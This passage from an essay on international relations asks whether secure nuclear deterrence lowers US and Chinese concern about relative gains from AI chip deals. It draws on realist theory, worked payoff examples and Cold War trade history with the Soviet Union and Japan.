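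A government needs very strong reasons to bomb a foreign data centre, but it can refuse to sell chips on a mild suspicion, because refusing risks little. Someone persuaded by Fearon that a Chinese lead in AGI would be no catastrophe has a good reason not to start a war over it, but might still prefer that China did not have the lead, and might think preventing it is worth the drawbacks of export controls.

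In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (Rodriguez 2026), an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Winter-Levy, who works on AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued that deterrence limits what any lead in AI can achieve. A state can press a nuclear-armed rival hard on many things, but the risk of nuclear escalation stops it when it presses on territory or the survival of the government. Winter-Levy pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has quite limited leverage over what Russia cares about most. A commentary from LawAI similarly concluded that the winner of the race to AGI will not "rule the world" if deterrence survives.

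The limit that deterrence places on damage is especially useful when nobody knows how much a shipment of chips would change the military odds. If deterrence limits the damage, the country survives even a badly mistaken forecast, so a cautious official has less need to plan for the largest shift. Without that limit, a small chance of an enormous Chinese gain could outweigh every other consideration.

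Secure nuclear arsenals limit how far a rival can push a state, but they still leave room for a great deal of pressure. Winter-Levy described the record of sanctions, cyber operations and propaganda against nuclear-armed states as extremely mixed on issues the target cared about a lot. On less important issues, a state may give in long before anyone mentions nuclear weapons. Russia has resisted sanctions over Ukraine, but it has not prevented them, and they have cost it money.

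### Missions instead of gaps

Realists can accept most of this. Charles Glaser argued in *Realists as Optimists* (1994–95) that a state's security depends on its ability to carry out particular military missions, and that realists had been wrong to measure it by power in general. On this view, a gap in wealth or technology matters only if it changes which missions each side can perform.

Applied to the United States and China, the idea gives different answers for different missions:

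| Mission | What it depends on | Would a rival's larger AI gain make it harder? |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying the attacker's cities after a nuclear strike | enough surviving warheads that can get through | only if the rival learns to find or intercept them |
| Keeping an invader out of the homeland | mostly the same warheads | hardly |
| Winning a conventional battle near Taiwan | forces compared with the rival's | yes |
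| Destroying the rival's nuclear weapons before it can fire them | finding nearly all of them at once | yes, if the rival uses its gain to hide or multiply them |

A government can ignore most of its rival's gains if it wants only to deter an attack on its homeland. If it also wants to be able to disarm its rival, it has to stay ahead, and each improvement the rival makes sets it back. Some of a government's concern for relative gains, k, therefore comes from the missions it chooses, and it could lower k by giving one up.

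### Planning for the worst

The argument so far assumes that governments consider how likely an attack is. Many realists think they don't, though Brooks showed in *Dueling Realisms* (1997) that realists disagree about this. Waltz and his followers hold that states respond to the mere possibility of war. Other realists, among whom Brooks counted Jervis and Glaser, think states respond to its probability, which varies with technology, geography and economic conditions. Waltz's school also expects a state to put immediate military safety ahead of economic growth whenever the two conflict, while the others expect it to give up a little safety when the economic return is large enough.

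Suppose the chip deal gives the United States 3 units but raises by a tenth of a percentage point the chance that China will one day be able to disarm it, a disaster equal to a loss of 1,000 units. The expected loss is 1 unit, so a government that weighs probabilities signs. A government that looks only at the worst outcome refuses, because it treats a deterrent that is 99.9 per cent secure as if it had no deterrent at all.

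Brooks compared this way of thinking to minimax, the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But China might learn to find American submarines whether or not it buys the chips. If so, the worst outcome is the same with or without the deal, and under strict minimax the 3 units are a reason to sign. An official who wants to refuse has to argue that the deal makes the disaster more likely, but minimax doesn't take probability into account.

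A second comparison in Brooks's article fits governments better. Psychologists have found that people will pay far more to cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10 per cent to zero than from 20 per cent to 10. A secure deterrent brings the chance of conquest close to zero, and officials who think this way would go to great lengths to keep it there. They might accept China growing rich from AI and still reject any sale that had even a slight bearing on submarines. Secure deterrence would then lower k for most goods but leave it very high for a few.

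Brooks's main evidence that states weigh probabilities is Ukraine's decision to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union. In 1993 the realist John Mearsheimer predicted that Ukraine would keep them, since its far stronger neighbour might attack. By June 1996 Ukraine had sent the last of its 1,900 warheads to Russia. The United States pledged more than $900 million in direct aid, and Russia offered to forgive oil and gas debts worth billions. Brooks concluded that Ukraine's government had accepted some military risk for a large economic gain. That still seems to describe what Ukraine did, but after the Russian invasions of 2014 and 2022, few governments would follow its example.

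### What leaders believe about their own safety

Even a government that weighs probabilities may get them wrong. In another chapter of the same collection, the political scientist Karl Mueller argued that decision-makers' beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence and stability than how close it is or what it can do. Leaders who think that falling behind in AI would threaten their state's survival may be drawn to sabotage, cyberattacks or missile strikes on a rival's laboratories and data centres, whether or not the threat is real. The same belief would lead them to refuse a chip deal much more readily, because refusing to sell is much easier than attacking.

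Such fears are hard to correct with evidence. A network of sensors across an ocean floor would be visible while a country was building it. But Winter-Levy noted that a country could also make a sudden leap in tracking missiles by using AI to analyse intelligence it already collects, and its rival might never find out. So even if the rival sees no sensors, it can't conclude that its submarines are safe, and it may assume that the leap has happened.

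Mueller thought one government might feel this fear less than the other. China's leaders might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, expecting China to use it more effectively. They might also doubt that Washington could control a system that a private laboratory had built. Such a government would care more about copying the technology than about who invented it, and might see little danger in an agreement that gave American firms the larger share of the profit.

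He also listed ways a state can dissuade a rival from attacking, including protecting its laboratories, threatening retaliation, and making peace more rewarding, for example by sharing technology. If China gained 6 units every year from an arrangement that an attack would end, attacking would mean losing those 6 units a year in addition to any other losses. Part of China's gain would then benefit the United States by discouraging an attack. Grieco's formula omits this benefit because it always counts the rival's larger share as a loss. The effect depends on the gain continuing, since China would have nothing further to lose after a single large shipment.

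### Do Washington and Beijing trust their deterrents?

If China regarded its deterrent as fully secure, it would have little reason to enlarge it. The US Defense Department estimated that China's stockpile was in the low 200s in 2020 and that it had more than 600 operational warheads by mid-2024. The department expected more than 1,000 by 2030. That would still be far fewer than the United States or Russia has, but it is very fast growth for a country that had kept a small arsenal for decades.

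Beijing might want the extra warheads so that more could survive an American first strike and get through missile defences. Suppose a strike destroyed 95 per cent of China's weapons and the defences could stop 8 of the rest. With an arsenal of 200, 10 would survive and 2 would get through, compared with 50 and 42 from an arsenal of 1,000. A government could reasonably doubt that the smaller arsenal would deter a determined enemy, and would have much less reason to doubt the larger one. China may have other purposes too, such as status or a freer hand over Taiwan, and we can't tell from warhead counts which matters most. But the build-up is what one would expect if Beijing thought its deterrent needed strengthening.

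The United States has less cause to worry about its own retaliatory force, much of which is at sea, but it may not accept China's. Mutual vulnerability was for a time part of official American policy. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's legacy, says the idea arguably lay behind the 1972 agreements with Moscow that limited missile defences and long-range missiles. It adds that the United States pursued nuclear coercion as well as stability. Winter-Levy described a long-standing American policy of "damage limitation", which means being able to destroy many of an enemy's weapons so that fewer reach the United States. Its supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. Critics reply that the capability is unusable, because no president would willingly lose even two, and that it adds danger.

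Missile defence serves the same policy. In May 2025, President Trump announced the design of Golden Dome, a planned shield over the whole country, and said it would cost $175 billion and take about three years to complete. Winter-Levy estimated a cost of around $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Interceptors in orbit are especially expensive because most are on the wrong side of the planet at any given moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, estimated that it would take more than 1,600 of them to reliably stop a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile.

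On those numbers, Golden Dome would not free the United States from Chinese retaliation. But Beijing has to plan for the possibility that the system works better than its critics expect, and that it has to intercept only the missiles that survive an American first strike. Similarly, Fearon thought that American missile defence and the US withdrawal from the 1972 treaty limiting it seem to have contributed to Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop. Measures like these can restore a deterrent, but they also show that the country taking them did not assume its deterrent was secure.

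All of this depends on deterrence surviving AI, a question Goldstein and Salib (2025) take up in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* and on which specialists disagree. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of designing and building military hardware to about a tenth. A country well ahead could then afford satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, and interceptors that cost less than the missiles they stop. Its rival could not add warheads fast enough to keep up. Fearon thinks an attacker could never be confident of success, because thousands of untested steps would all have to work at once and the defender could respond with decoys or even move its submarines into lakes. Edward Geist, whose view appears in Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence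 for Deterrence*, expects AI to help the side that is hiding. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a middle position, that deterrents give a country time but it needs its own AI industry to use that time. If Pimpale is right, a deterrent stays secure only while the gap in AI stays small, and the case for ignoring relative gains fails for the technologies that widen that gap.

Even with deterrence intact, the two governments' nuclear policies affect how each sees an AI agreement. A China with 1,000 warheads can accept an American lead in AI more easily than a China with 200 could, because the lead is less likely to leave it defenceless. Golden Dome makes an American lead harder to accept, because it gives Beijing a reason to question whether each American gain in computing will end up guiding interceptors. If Washington wanted China to sign an agreement from which American companies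 gained more, it could offer to limit its missile defences. That would be one of the smaller concessions available, since those defences probably could not stop China's arsenal anyway.

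## Which relative losses would still matter if neither side could be conquered?

Even a realist who accepts that nuclear weapons prevent conquest may expect states to go on comparing their gains. Waltz (1993), in *The Emerging Structure of International Politics*, argued that because these weapons limit the use of force between great powers, economic and technological competition between them should intensify. He asked why governments would worry more about competitiveness just as they had less to fear from foreign armies, and gave four reasons:

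- Anarchy persists, so leaders still care where their country stands.
- Economic and technical advances build on one another, so a small lead can become a large one.
- States that cannot use force against each other still want to influence events, and the more productive ones have more ways to do it.
- Nobody knows what the future will require, so states value a larger base of resources above present comfort.

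Anarchy and uncertainty are much older than nuclear weapons, so they can explain why the competition continues but not why it should intensify. To explain that, Waltz needed his argument that governments will rely more on other means of influence when they lose one.

The argument about compounding is plausible for AI, especially if AI systems speed up the development of their successors, but a lead compounds only while the leader keeps growing faster. Waltz illustrated the argument by citing projections to 2010 that had the United States growing at 1.90 per cent a year and Japan at 4.09 per cent. Over 30 years, that difference would nearly double the size of Japan's economy relative to America's. Instead, Japan's growth slowed sharply in the 1990s.

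Waltz also cited an informal survey in which Robert Reich, later the US labor secretary, asked six groups to choose between two futures for the next decade. In one, the American economy grew by 25 per cent and Japan's by 75 per cent. In the other, America's grew by 10 per cent and Japan's by 10.3 per cent. Only the economists chose the first, and they did so unanimously.

That choice requires only mild concern about relative gains, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. With those growth rates in Grieco's formula, anyone whose k is above about 0.3 prefers the slower pair. A person with a k of 0.31 would still value the 3-and-6 chip deal at about 2.1 units and sign it.

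### Bargaining when nobody will attack

Military strength can also affect relations between states that will never fight. In Fearon's 2018 model, states use arms to deter attack or take territory, but arms also influence how they settle disputed issues. States can cooperate on those issues by limiting military competition, but only to the extent that each still does at least as well under the existing arrangement as it would by attacking. Fearon calls this limit the "war constraint", and its tightness depends partly on how much the states choose to arm.

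In the earlier example, A and B may also have to pay for their arms. Each receives 100 units a year, and war is worth 96 to either of them, assuming that the winner no longer needs an army. If each spends 3 a year on arms, peace is worth 97 and holds. If each spends 5, peace is worth 95 and both would rather fight. Each state armed to protect itself, but the expense made peace less worth keeping. Fearon traces the costs of anarchy to this feedback, whereas the more familiar theory traces them to uncertainty about whether the other side wants territory.

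If A and B would each lose 100 in a war, even certain victory is worth no more than staying at peace and spending nothing on arms. They could therefore disarm almost completely without inviting an attack, or spend heavily without making war attractive. How much they arm depends on what else arms are good for. If the side with stronger forces gets more of whatever they dispute, each has a reason to outbuild the other even though neither would attack.

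The same reasoning applies to a deal that makes one side stronger. Suppose war is out of the question, and A and B divide a dispute worth 20 units according to their bargaining power, starting with 10 each. The deal is still worth 3 to A and 6 to B. If B's gain shifts the shares by 5 percentage points toward B, A loses 1 unit in the dispute but still comes out 2 ahead, so it accepts. If the shift is 20 points, A loses 4 units and refuses. A acts as if k were one-third in the first case and one and one-third in the second, although it cares only about its own payoff.

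| Value of the dispute | Shift in shares that cancels A's gain of 3 |
|---|---|
| 5 | none; A has only 2.5 to lose |
| 20 | 15 points |
| 60 | 5 points |
| 300 | 1 point |

When the danger was war, A could accept some shift in B's favor because fighting would harm B too. If B can press its advantage with little harm to itself, every point of the shift counts against the deal.

On the other hand, A has much less to lose, at most its 10 units in the dispute. The two states together gain 9 units from the deal, so they can find an acceptable split whenever A loses less than 9 from the shift, provided B compensates A before becoming stronger. With a 20-point shift, an even split of 4.5 each would leave A half a unit ahead. When B's gain could lead to conquest, A sometimes had too much to lose for any split to satisfy it. States that are safe from conquest should therefore bargain more over terms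 and reject fewer deals.

A dispute that comes up every year is more serious. If A gains 3 units once but loses 1 unit every year afterwards, its total losses exceed its gain by the fourth year. How much Washington or Beijing should worry depends on how large their disputes are, how long they last and how much a lead in AI would change their outcomes.

### A limited war over Taiwan

Taiwan is probably the largest of these disputes, and the one most likely to involve fighting. In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder described what scholars now call the stability–instability paradox. The more confident two nuclear powers are that neither will start a nuclear war, the safer it may seem to start a smaller one.

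In the earlier island dispute, B values the island at 50 units and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. If B sees a 5 per cent chance that the fighting will turn nuclear, its expected loss from nuclear war is 50, so even certain victory isn't worth it. At 2 per cent, the expected loss falls to 20. Leaving aside its ordinary losses, B then gains by attacking if its chance of taking the island is above 40 per cent. An improvement in AI that raised this chance from 35 to 45 per cent would change B's decision, but it would make no difference if the nuclear risk were still 5 per cent. A may therefore worry more about B's military AI as nuclear war becomes less likely.

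The National Interest's *America Must Prepare for 'Limited War'* argues that even if two nuclear powers both want to limit a war, they still compete to win it, and how they limit it may decide who wins.

The clearest example of a conventional war between nuclear-armed states is the Kargil war of 1999. India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons the year before, and Pakistani troops still crossed into Indian-held territory in Kashmir. India fought to push them out but kept its aircraft on its own side of the Line of Control. The nuclear risk did not prevent the war, though it probably helped to contain it. Neither country had a mature second-strike force at the time, however, so Kargil is an imperfect test of what happens when both deterrents are secure. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had such forces for much of the Cold War, avoided any comparable battle.

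Lombard's undergraduate thesis, *Second-Strike Nuclear Forces and Neorealist Theory*, argues that nuclear powers are deterred from fighting even limited wars with each other, because each side has to fear that the fighting will become unlimited. Lombard relies on the strategist Desmond Ball, who thought leaders might control a nuclear exchange for only a few days or a few tens of detonations before explosions, radiation and jamming cut them off from their own forces.

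This argument is persuasive about limited nuclear war, but a war over Taiwan could begin with conventional weapons only. Lombard also concedes that a state losing a limited war would probably accept defeat rather than annihilation, because it would keep its sovereignty. That could encourage an attacker. Defeat near Taiwan gives Washington the best reason, among the losses still possible under secure deterrence, to care about China's relative gains, but only in AI that would help in such a war.

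### Supplies, sabotage and dependence

A rival can also do damage without sending troops. The economist Albert Hirschman explained in 1945 that any sovereign state can interrupt its own trade, which also interrupts its partners' trade. A partner then has to find new markets and suppliers, and if it can't, it faces "economic adjustment and lasting impoverishment" (quoted in Mattoo, Ruta and Staiger, *Geopolitics and the World Trading System*, World Bank working paper, 2024). A state gets the most leverage from goods that few others can supply, often called chokepoints.

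China's restrictions on rare-earth exports in 2025 show how one nuclear power can put economic pressure on another. The restrictions interrupted production at car factories abroad, and neither China's nor America's nuclear weapons were much use in the dispute. Each government later eased its own controls in return for relief from the other's.

Cyberattacks can apply similar pressure. In 2007, after Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial, a cyberattack that Lombard attributes to Russia temporarily paralysed Estonian telecommunications and the websites of banks, newspapers and the government. Estonia belonged to NATO, which has three nuclear-armed members, but nobody responded with force. A country with better AI might carry out such attacks more easily or defend against them better.

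Lombard thinks economic isolation can threaten a nuclear-armed state's survival, but only over the medium or long term. The main evidence is the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 1986 that superior economies surrounded his country, not invincible armies, and Western trade restrictions had made its poor productivity worse. But historians still disagree about why the Soviet state collapsed, and one of the scholars Lombard cites for the economic explanation thought the Soviet economy was in no danger of grinding to a halt. The Soviet case is better evidence that economic isolation weakens a nuclear power than that it can destroy one.

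Lombard also suggests that such coercion has a limit, because an embargo severe enough to threaten a nuclear power's vital interests would resemble a nuclear first strike and might provoke the same response. This seems doubtful. In 1954 the Eisenhower administration threatened massive nuclear retaliation even for local aggression, and critics immediately replied that nobody would believe the threat. A threat to destroy cities over a shortage of magnets or chips would be even harder to believe.

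The better reason for calm is that each side depends on the other, and the side that gains more from a trade usually loses more when it stops. If A and B end their 3-and-6 deal, A loses 3 a year and B loses 6. B's larger gain therefore gives A leverage over B, the reverse of what realists fear. The United States gives up that leverage when it sells chips but keeps it when it rents out computing power, because an American data centre operator can cut off a Chinese customer at short notice.

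A country can also reduce its own dependence without an agreement. Mattoo and colleagues note that it can use policies that change domestic prices, so that its firms produce more of a vital good or its people consume less of it. A government might do this even if it cared nothing for its rival's power, but trying to make the rival more dependent is part of a contest over relative power. When the US government pays for a new mine or chip factory, it may be pursuing either aim or both.

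### Industries with room for one leader

A rival's commercial success can itself be a loss for the other country. In the early 1980s the economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer showed how this could happen in industries with few firms and high profits. Their work became part of strategic trade theory, which studies how governments can help their own firms capture profits that would otherwise go to foreign ones.

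Suppose the market for some AI service has room for one firm. A firm alone in the market earns 10, but if firms from A and B both enter, each loses 2. Now B's government promises its firm a subsidy of 3. That firm would make money even against a competitor, so it enters for certain, and A's firm stays out to avoid losing 2. B's economy gains 10, because the subsidy only moves 3 from its taxpayers to its firm. A loses its chance of winning the same 10.

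A's government would object to this even with a k of zero, because it wanted the 10 units for itself. It might also reject a chip deal for the same reason. If the deal brings A 3 units but makes B's firm over 30 percentage points more likely to capture the market, A's expected loss is larger than its gain.

Waltz traced this idea to Friedrich List, a nineteenth-century German economist who thought a country should build its power to produce, even if buying abroad would make it richer today. List believed that free trade suited the least and most developed countries, but that those in between needed tariffs to protect young industries that had some chance of competing later. Japan's planners reasoned similarly after the Second World War. One of them, Miyohei Shinohara, complained that classical economics ignored how an industry's advantages might change over 10 or 20 years. Waltz took Japan's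 rise as evidence that such policies could work.

But this kind of policy is easy to copy. If A's government also promises 3, both firms enter and both countries lose 2. A government also has to know beforehand which industries will bring large profits and how many firms they can support. If several companies can build similar AI systems, competition will push prices down and most of the benefit will go to the people and businesses that use them, including those in a country that lost the race to build the best model. That country could still benefit greatly from AI. The fear of losing an industry is most reasonable where a few firms can keep others out for a long time, as they can in the market for machines that make advanced chips.

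### Influence over other countries

The United States and the Soviet Union competed for influence worldwide while their nuclear arsenals kept them from attacking each other. Waltz cited a count by Barry Blechman and Stephen Kaplan, who found that in the three decades or so after 1946 the United States used its armed forces to intervene in other countries' affairs about twice as often as the Soviet Union did. Washington also used its economic power to win friends throughout the period.

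AI could offer similar opportunities. A government that runs its tax office and hospitals on Chinese or American systems needs updates, repairs and trained staff, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the supplier. That might affect how it votes at the United Nations or what it decides about a naval base. A country whose systems are widely used also gets more say over technical rules, which its own firms can then meet more cheaply than competitors can. Prestige may matter as well. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Barnhart's work on the role of prestige in the US–Soviet space race and on possible parallels in AI.

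Such a contest can come close to the two-player case in which concern for relative gains does the most harm, because a base that goes to one side is usually closed to the other. But wealth does not automatically bring influence. Waltz expected Japan to lead an economic bloc in East Asia, partly because it was using development aid to draw its neighbours closer, but the bloc never formed.

His theory even gives a reason why a leader's influence might shrink. He expected states to side with the weaker power because the stronger one threatens them, "if only by pressing its preferred policies on other states". If he was right, a large American lead in AI could push some countries towards China, and a large Chinese lead could push some towards the United States. Third countries can also buy from both, or use an offer from one to get better terms from the other. Either side could still lose influence,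 but the loss would often be partial and reversible. It therefore seems a poor reason to give up a valuable agreement, unless the agreement clearly decides who will supply a region for years.

### Trade between governments that want to be ahead

A government that takes these dangers seriously might try to stay ahead of its rival in every area. Mattoo and colleagues asked whether two such governments could still benefit from a trade agreement. In their model, each government weighs its own country's welfare and its rival's as in Grieco's formula.

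In the model, without an agreement, a government that cares only about its own country raises its tariff until a further small increase would no longer help. A government that also cares about relative power raises it further, because the increase hurts its rival. Suppose a higher tariff would make A lose 0.1 units and B lose 1 unit, a relative gain of 0.9 for A. If k, the weight A gives to relative gains, is zero, A doesn't raise the tariff. If k is 0.2, A values the increase at −0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.08 and raises it. B may do the same in return, though in some versions of the model one side responds to its rival's higher tariff by lowering its own.

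Rivalry does not change which pairs of tariffs are efficient, in the sense that neither government could do better without the other doing worse. Both governments still welcome an equal rise in their countries' welfare, though a higher k narrows the range of unequal splits they will accept, as it did in the chip deal. The case for cooperation disappears only when both governments care about nothing but being ahead.

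The paper illustrates giving up wealth for relative power with an example that Mearsheimer took from Adam Smith. England's Navigation Act of 1651 required foreign goods to arrive in English ships or in ships from the country that produced them. It hurt English trade, but it hurt the Dutch more, and Smith approved because Holland was the only naval power that could endanger England. His defence of the act depended on the danger of attack. If both countries have secure deterrents, anyone defending a similar law has to point to one of the lesser dangers instead.

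In the model, growing rivalry is a bigger problem for existing agreements than for new ones. The old tariffs remain efficient, but each side's position if talks fail changes, so one side can demand better terms. The other must then make concessions for nothing in return, which breaks the World Trade Organization's principle of reciprocity. If it refuses, the two governments may let the agreement collapse and rebuild it from higher tariffs. Some of the recent trade conflict could therefore be an expensive renegotiation rather than proof that the two countries have nothing left to gain from each other.

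The model also leaves out how today's gains affect later bargaining power, and it takes the desire to be ahead as given. A government facing the 20-point shift in the earlier example would need better terms than the model implies, because it has to make up for a later loss as well as accept the present gap.

### Disputes over whose terms to adopt

Some disputes that look like contests over relative gains are simpler disagreements about how to cooperate. In 1991 the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that governments often agree that they need a common arrangement but disagree about which one. He called this "life on the Pareto frontier", where the frontier is the set of deals that neither side can improve on for itself without making the other worse off. National power tends to decide these distributional conflicts.

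Suppose A and B need a common standard for identifying AI-generated video. Each would gain 6 units from its own standard and 3 from the other's, and both would get nothing without a common standard. Once they have chosen one, neither has a reason to cheat. But each will press for its own standard, even if both have a k of zero. Each would also like more power, because the stronger side can more easily insist on its own standard. An observer could easily mistake this behavior for a fear of being overtaken.

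Krasner's evidence came from international communications. Governments created common rules for telecommunications and for dividing up the radio spectrum, where none of them could settle the matter alone. For example, two stations on the same frequency drown each other out, however powerful their governments are. The rules changed as national power changed, but some always existed. Power was more lopsided in radio broadcasting and in satellite observation of the earth, where a country with a satellite can photograph its neighbours without their permission. Governments also disagreed about basic principles in both areas, so no common rules emerged.

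Secure deterrence does little to settle such disputes, since neither side feared conquest to begin with. A payment can settle them. If B gives A 1.5 units to adopt B's standard, each ends up with 4.5.

Krasner's distinction also suggests a way to tell the two motives apart. While both standards are available, A's refusal of B's could come from either motive. If A's own standard is no longer available, a government that was only holding out for better terms will accept B's, because a payoff of 3 is better than nothing, but a government whose k is above 1 will still refuse.

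## Did rivals and allies in the nuclear age stop worrying about relative gains?

If secure deterrence lowers k, governments should have worried less about a rival's gains once both sides had second-strike forces. They should also have worried more when those deterrents became less secure, and less when they became more secure. American dealings with the Soviet Union, Japan and China provide evidence on both predictions.

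In the earlier example, A stopped worrying about B's gain once war would do B too much damage, and A's own weapons would do that damage. American fear of conquest should therefore have depended mainly on whether American, rather than Soviet, forces could survive a first strike. In the late 1950s some strategists doubted that American forces could, because the bombers sat on a small number of airfields. Those doubts eased after 1960, when the first submarines with Polaris missiles went to sea. By the late 1960s, by most accounts, the Soviet Union also had a force that could survive an American attack. So Washington should have relaxed during the 1960s and stayed relaxed.

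### Selling to the Soviet Union

Mastanduno (1998) notes in *Economics and Security in Statecraft and Scholarship* that the main combatants in the Second World War spent up to half their national product on it. He adds that once both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, it was no longer obvious that a country needed to be able to mobilise its economy on that scale.

American trade policy was slow to reflect this. After 1945, Washington offered the Soviet Union reconstruction loans, hoping to draw it into a postwar order that suited the United States. By 1947 that effort had failed, and American officials turned to a nearly complete embargo on trade and finance. From 1950, they coordinated with allies through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Its members agreed on lists of weapons and militarily useful goods that they would not sell to communist countries, and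 any member could veto an exception.

Although the embargo looks like a policy of giving up one's own gains to deny a rival larger ones, it also showed nervous allies that the United States was committed to the Cold War. A government with no concern for relative gains (a k of zero) might have accepted the same losses to hold its alliance together.

CoCom's members shortened their lists in 1954 and again in 1958, before either deterrent was fully secure, largely because Western European governments wanted the business. The United States kept its own wider restrictions until 1969, when Congress passed a law encouraging trade in goods without military importance. In October 1972, a few months after signing the treaties on missiles and missile defences, Washington and Moscow signed a trade agreement that promised the Soviet Union the same low tariffs as most other countries.

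The timing fits the prediction quite well. So does the reaction to the 1972 grain sales, in which Soviet buyers took roughly a quarter of the American wheat crop at prices Washington had subsidised. The public was angry mostly about the cost of food at home, an absolute loss, and much less about how cheap bread might strengthen the Soviet Union.

But the opening did not last. The Trade Act that President Ford signed in January 1975 made the lower tariffs conditional on freedom to emigrate, mainly for Soviet Jews, and a separate measure capped export credits. Moscow rejected the trade agreement. In 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter stopped most additional grain sales and suspended licences for advanced technology. Changes in the nuclear balance poorly explain these reversals, since neither country's deterrent had suddenly become less secure. Congress was responding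 to how the Soviet Union treated its citizens, and Carter to its use of force abroad.

President Reagan lifted the grain embargo on the Soviet Union in 1981 because it was hurting American farmers, while pressing the CoCom allies to tighten their controls on technology. The rival and the nuclear balance were the same in both cases, so a single value of k for the Soviet Union cannot explain the difference. Powell's emphasis on how far a rival can convert its gains into military advantage easily explains why the government would sell wheat but withhold computers.

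In one of the worst CoCom scandals, Toshiba Machine of Japan and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg sold a Soviet shipyard computer-controlled milling equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers. The sale took place in the early 1980s, and when it became public in 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. The American navy wanted to be able to hunt Soviet submarines in a war, and it had lost some of its advantage in doing so. Mutual vulnerability alone doesn't explain the alarm, because a country that accepts it should not mind quieter submarines making the Soviet deterrent more secure.

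### Why the arms race went on

Both superpowers also kept building nuclear weapons long after each could destroy the other. The Soviet stockpile reached about 40,000 warheads in 1986. In *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), the political scientist Brendan Rittenhouse Green studied American decisions between 1969 and 1979 and argued that competing was a rational response to a delicate balance. Small technical advances can put a state's second-strike force at risk, so the state has to keep investing just to preserve it. A state that could never disarm its rival can also benefit from making the rival doubt its own ability to retaliate, because the rival may then avoid crises or spend money on weapons that it is bad at making.

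Green found that American leaders used arms control to compete on better terms. They sought limits on the number of weapons, because Congress was reluctant to pay for more, but left room to improve quality, because the United States led in technology. James Schlesinger, the defense secretary, told his British counterpart that cruise missiles were attractive partly because they made verification harder.

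Competition of this kind also strengthens the case for export controls. A country that relies on better guidance systems and sensors to offset its rival's larger forces has good reason to keep the underlying technology from that rival. A relative loss in computing could therefore matter to Washington even though the Soviet Union had no hope of conquering the United States.

*The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, goes further than Green. According to the University of Virginia's *Statecraft Series*, which hosted them, the book explains why mutual assured destruction does not ensure peace and why rapid technological change will weaken deterrence. According to a review from Air University, the nuclear-revolution theory implies that nuclear powers should stop competing for security. Lieber and Press counter that a state can lose its second-strike capability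 or fail to acquire one, and that a state losing a conventional war may turn to nuclear weapons to stop the fighting. Nuclear powers therefore have reason to keep watching both the nuclear and conventional balances.

Defenders of the theory reply that leaders misread their situation. Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, argued that the theory is a claim that nuclear competition should wane, not a prediction that it will. In October 1969, President Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert worldwide to frighten Moscow into winning him concessions from North Vietnam, but the alert had no effect on Soviet leaders. Perkovich also thinks that much of the competition had little to do with strategy. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, used to tell Russian colleagues that Los Alamos's real enemy in the Cold War had been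 Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory. They would answer that it had been the same for them.

Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues (2021), in *Roundtable XXIII-11*, received Green's book more warmly but disputed how much it had overturned. One of them, Charles Glaser, denied that the theory implies that states should ignore an opponent's build-up. He argued that a state should respond vigorously if its ability to retaliate is in danger, and thought the United States had always been able to do so. Glaser accepted that, as Green had shown, Soviet submarines were easier to find than outsiders knew at the time, but noted that Soviet land-based missiles were very hard to destroy when the submarines were most exposed. Green agreed that mutual assured destruction lasted throughout the Cold War.

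Fiona Cunningham, another reviewer, noted that the documents do not show how American leaders expected a better arsenal to give them leverage in a crisis if the Soviet Union could still destroy a handful of American cities. She also thought the United States might be the exception, and that a similar book about China, with its small arsenal and its policy of using it only to retaliate, would probably be called "The Revolution that Succeeded". China's arsenal has grown quickly since then, which weakens her judgement, but China did spend decades without trying to match the superpowers.

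If leaders were mistaken to worry about relative gains, the theory can still be good advice, but it is much weaker as a prediction of what leaders will do. American officials in the 1970s had thousands of warheads, many of them on submarines that the Soviet Union could not reliably find, and they still cared about small advantages. Officials with equally secure deterrents today may make the same mistake about AI, if it is one.

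Arms races can also continue because the two sides cannot agree on how to end them. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon suggested that hard bargaining over terms may explain the early Cold War competition better than fear of cheating. In 1946, for instance, the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs after a system of international control was in place, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each side might have preferred the other's plan to a long arms race but still held out for its own.

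### Japan, an ally without nuclear weapons

The United States had no prospect of war with Japan in the 1980s. It had promised to defend Japan and kept tens of thousands of troops there. If fear of conquest were the only reason to care about relative gains, American officials should not have minded Japan gaining more than the United States.

For about two decades after the Second World War, the United States mostly didn't worry about Japan's relative gains. Mastanduno describes how Washington put up with high Japanese trade barriers, accepted limits on American investment in Japan, and even pushed American firms to give technology to their Japanese counterparts. A richer Japan was a stronger ally against the Soviet Union, and the United States could easily afford to be generous because it produced about 45 per cent of the world's output in the late 1940s.

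By the 1980s the alliance was still in place, but Americans had become more worried about decline. Borrus and Zysman (1991), in *Industrial Competitiveness and American National Security*, warned that relative economic decline and failing technological leadership would soon undermine American power. The US share of world output had already fallen to 25 per cent by the late 1960s and then stayed about the same for the next twenty years. The alarm was therefore loudest well after most of the decline, when trade deficits and strong Japanese competitors had made it visible.

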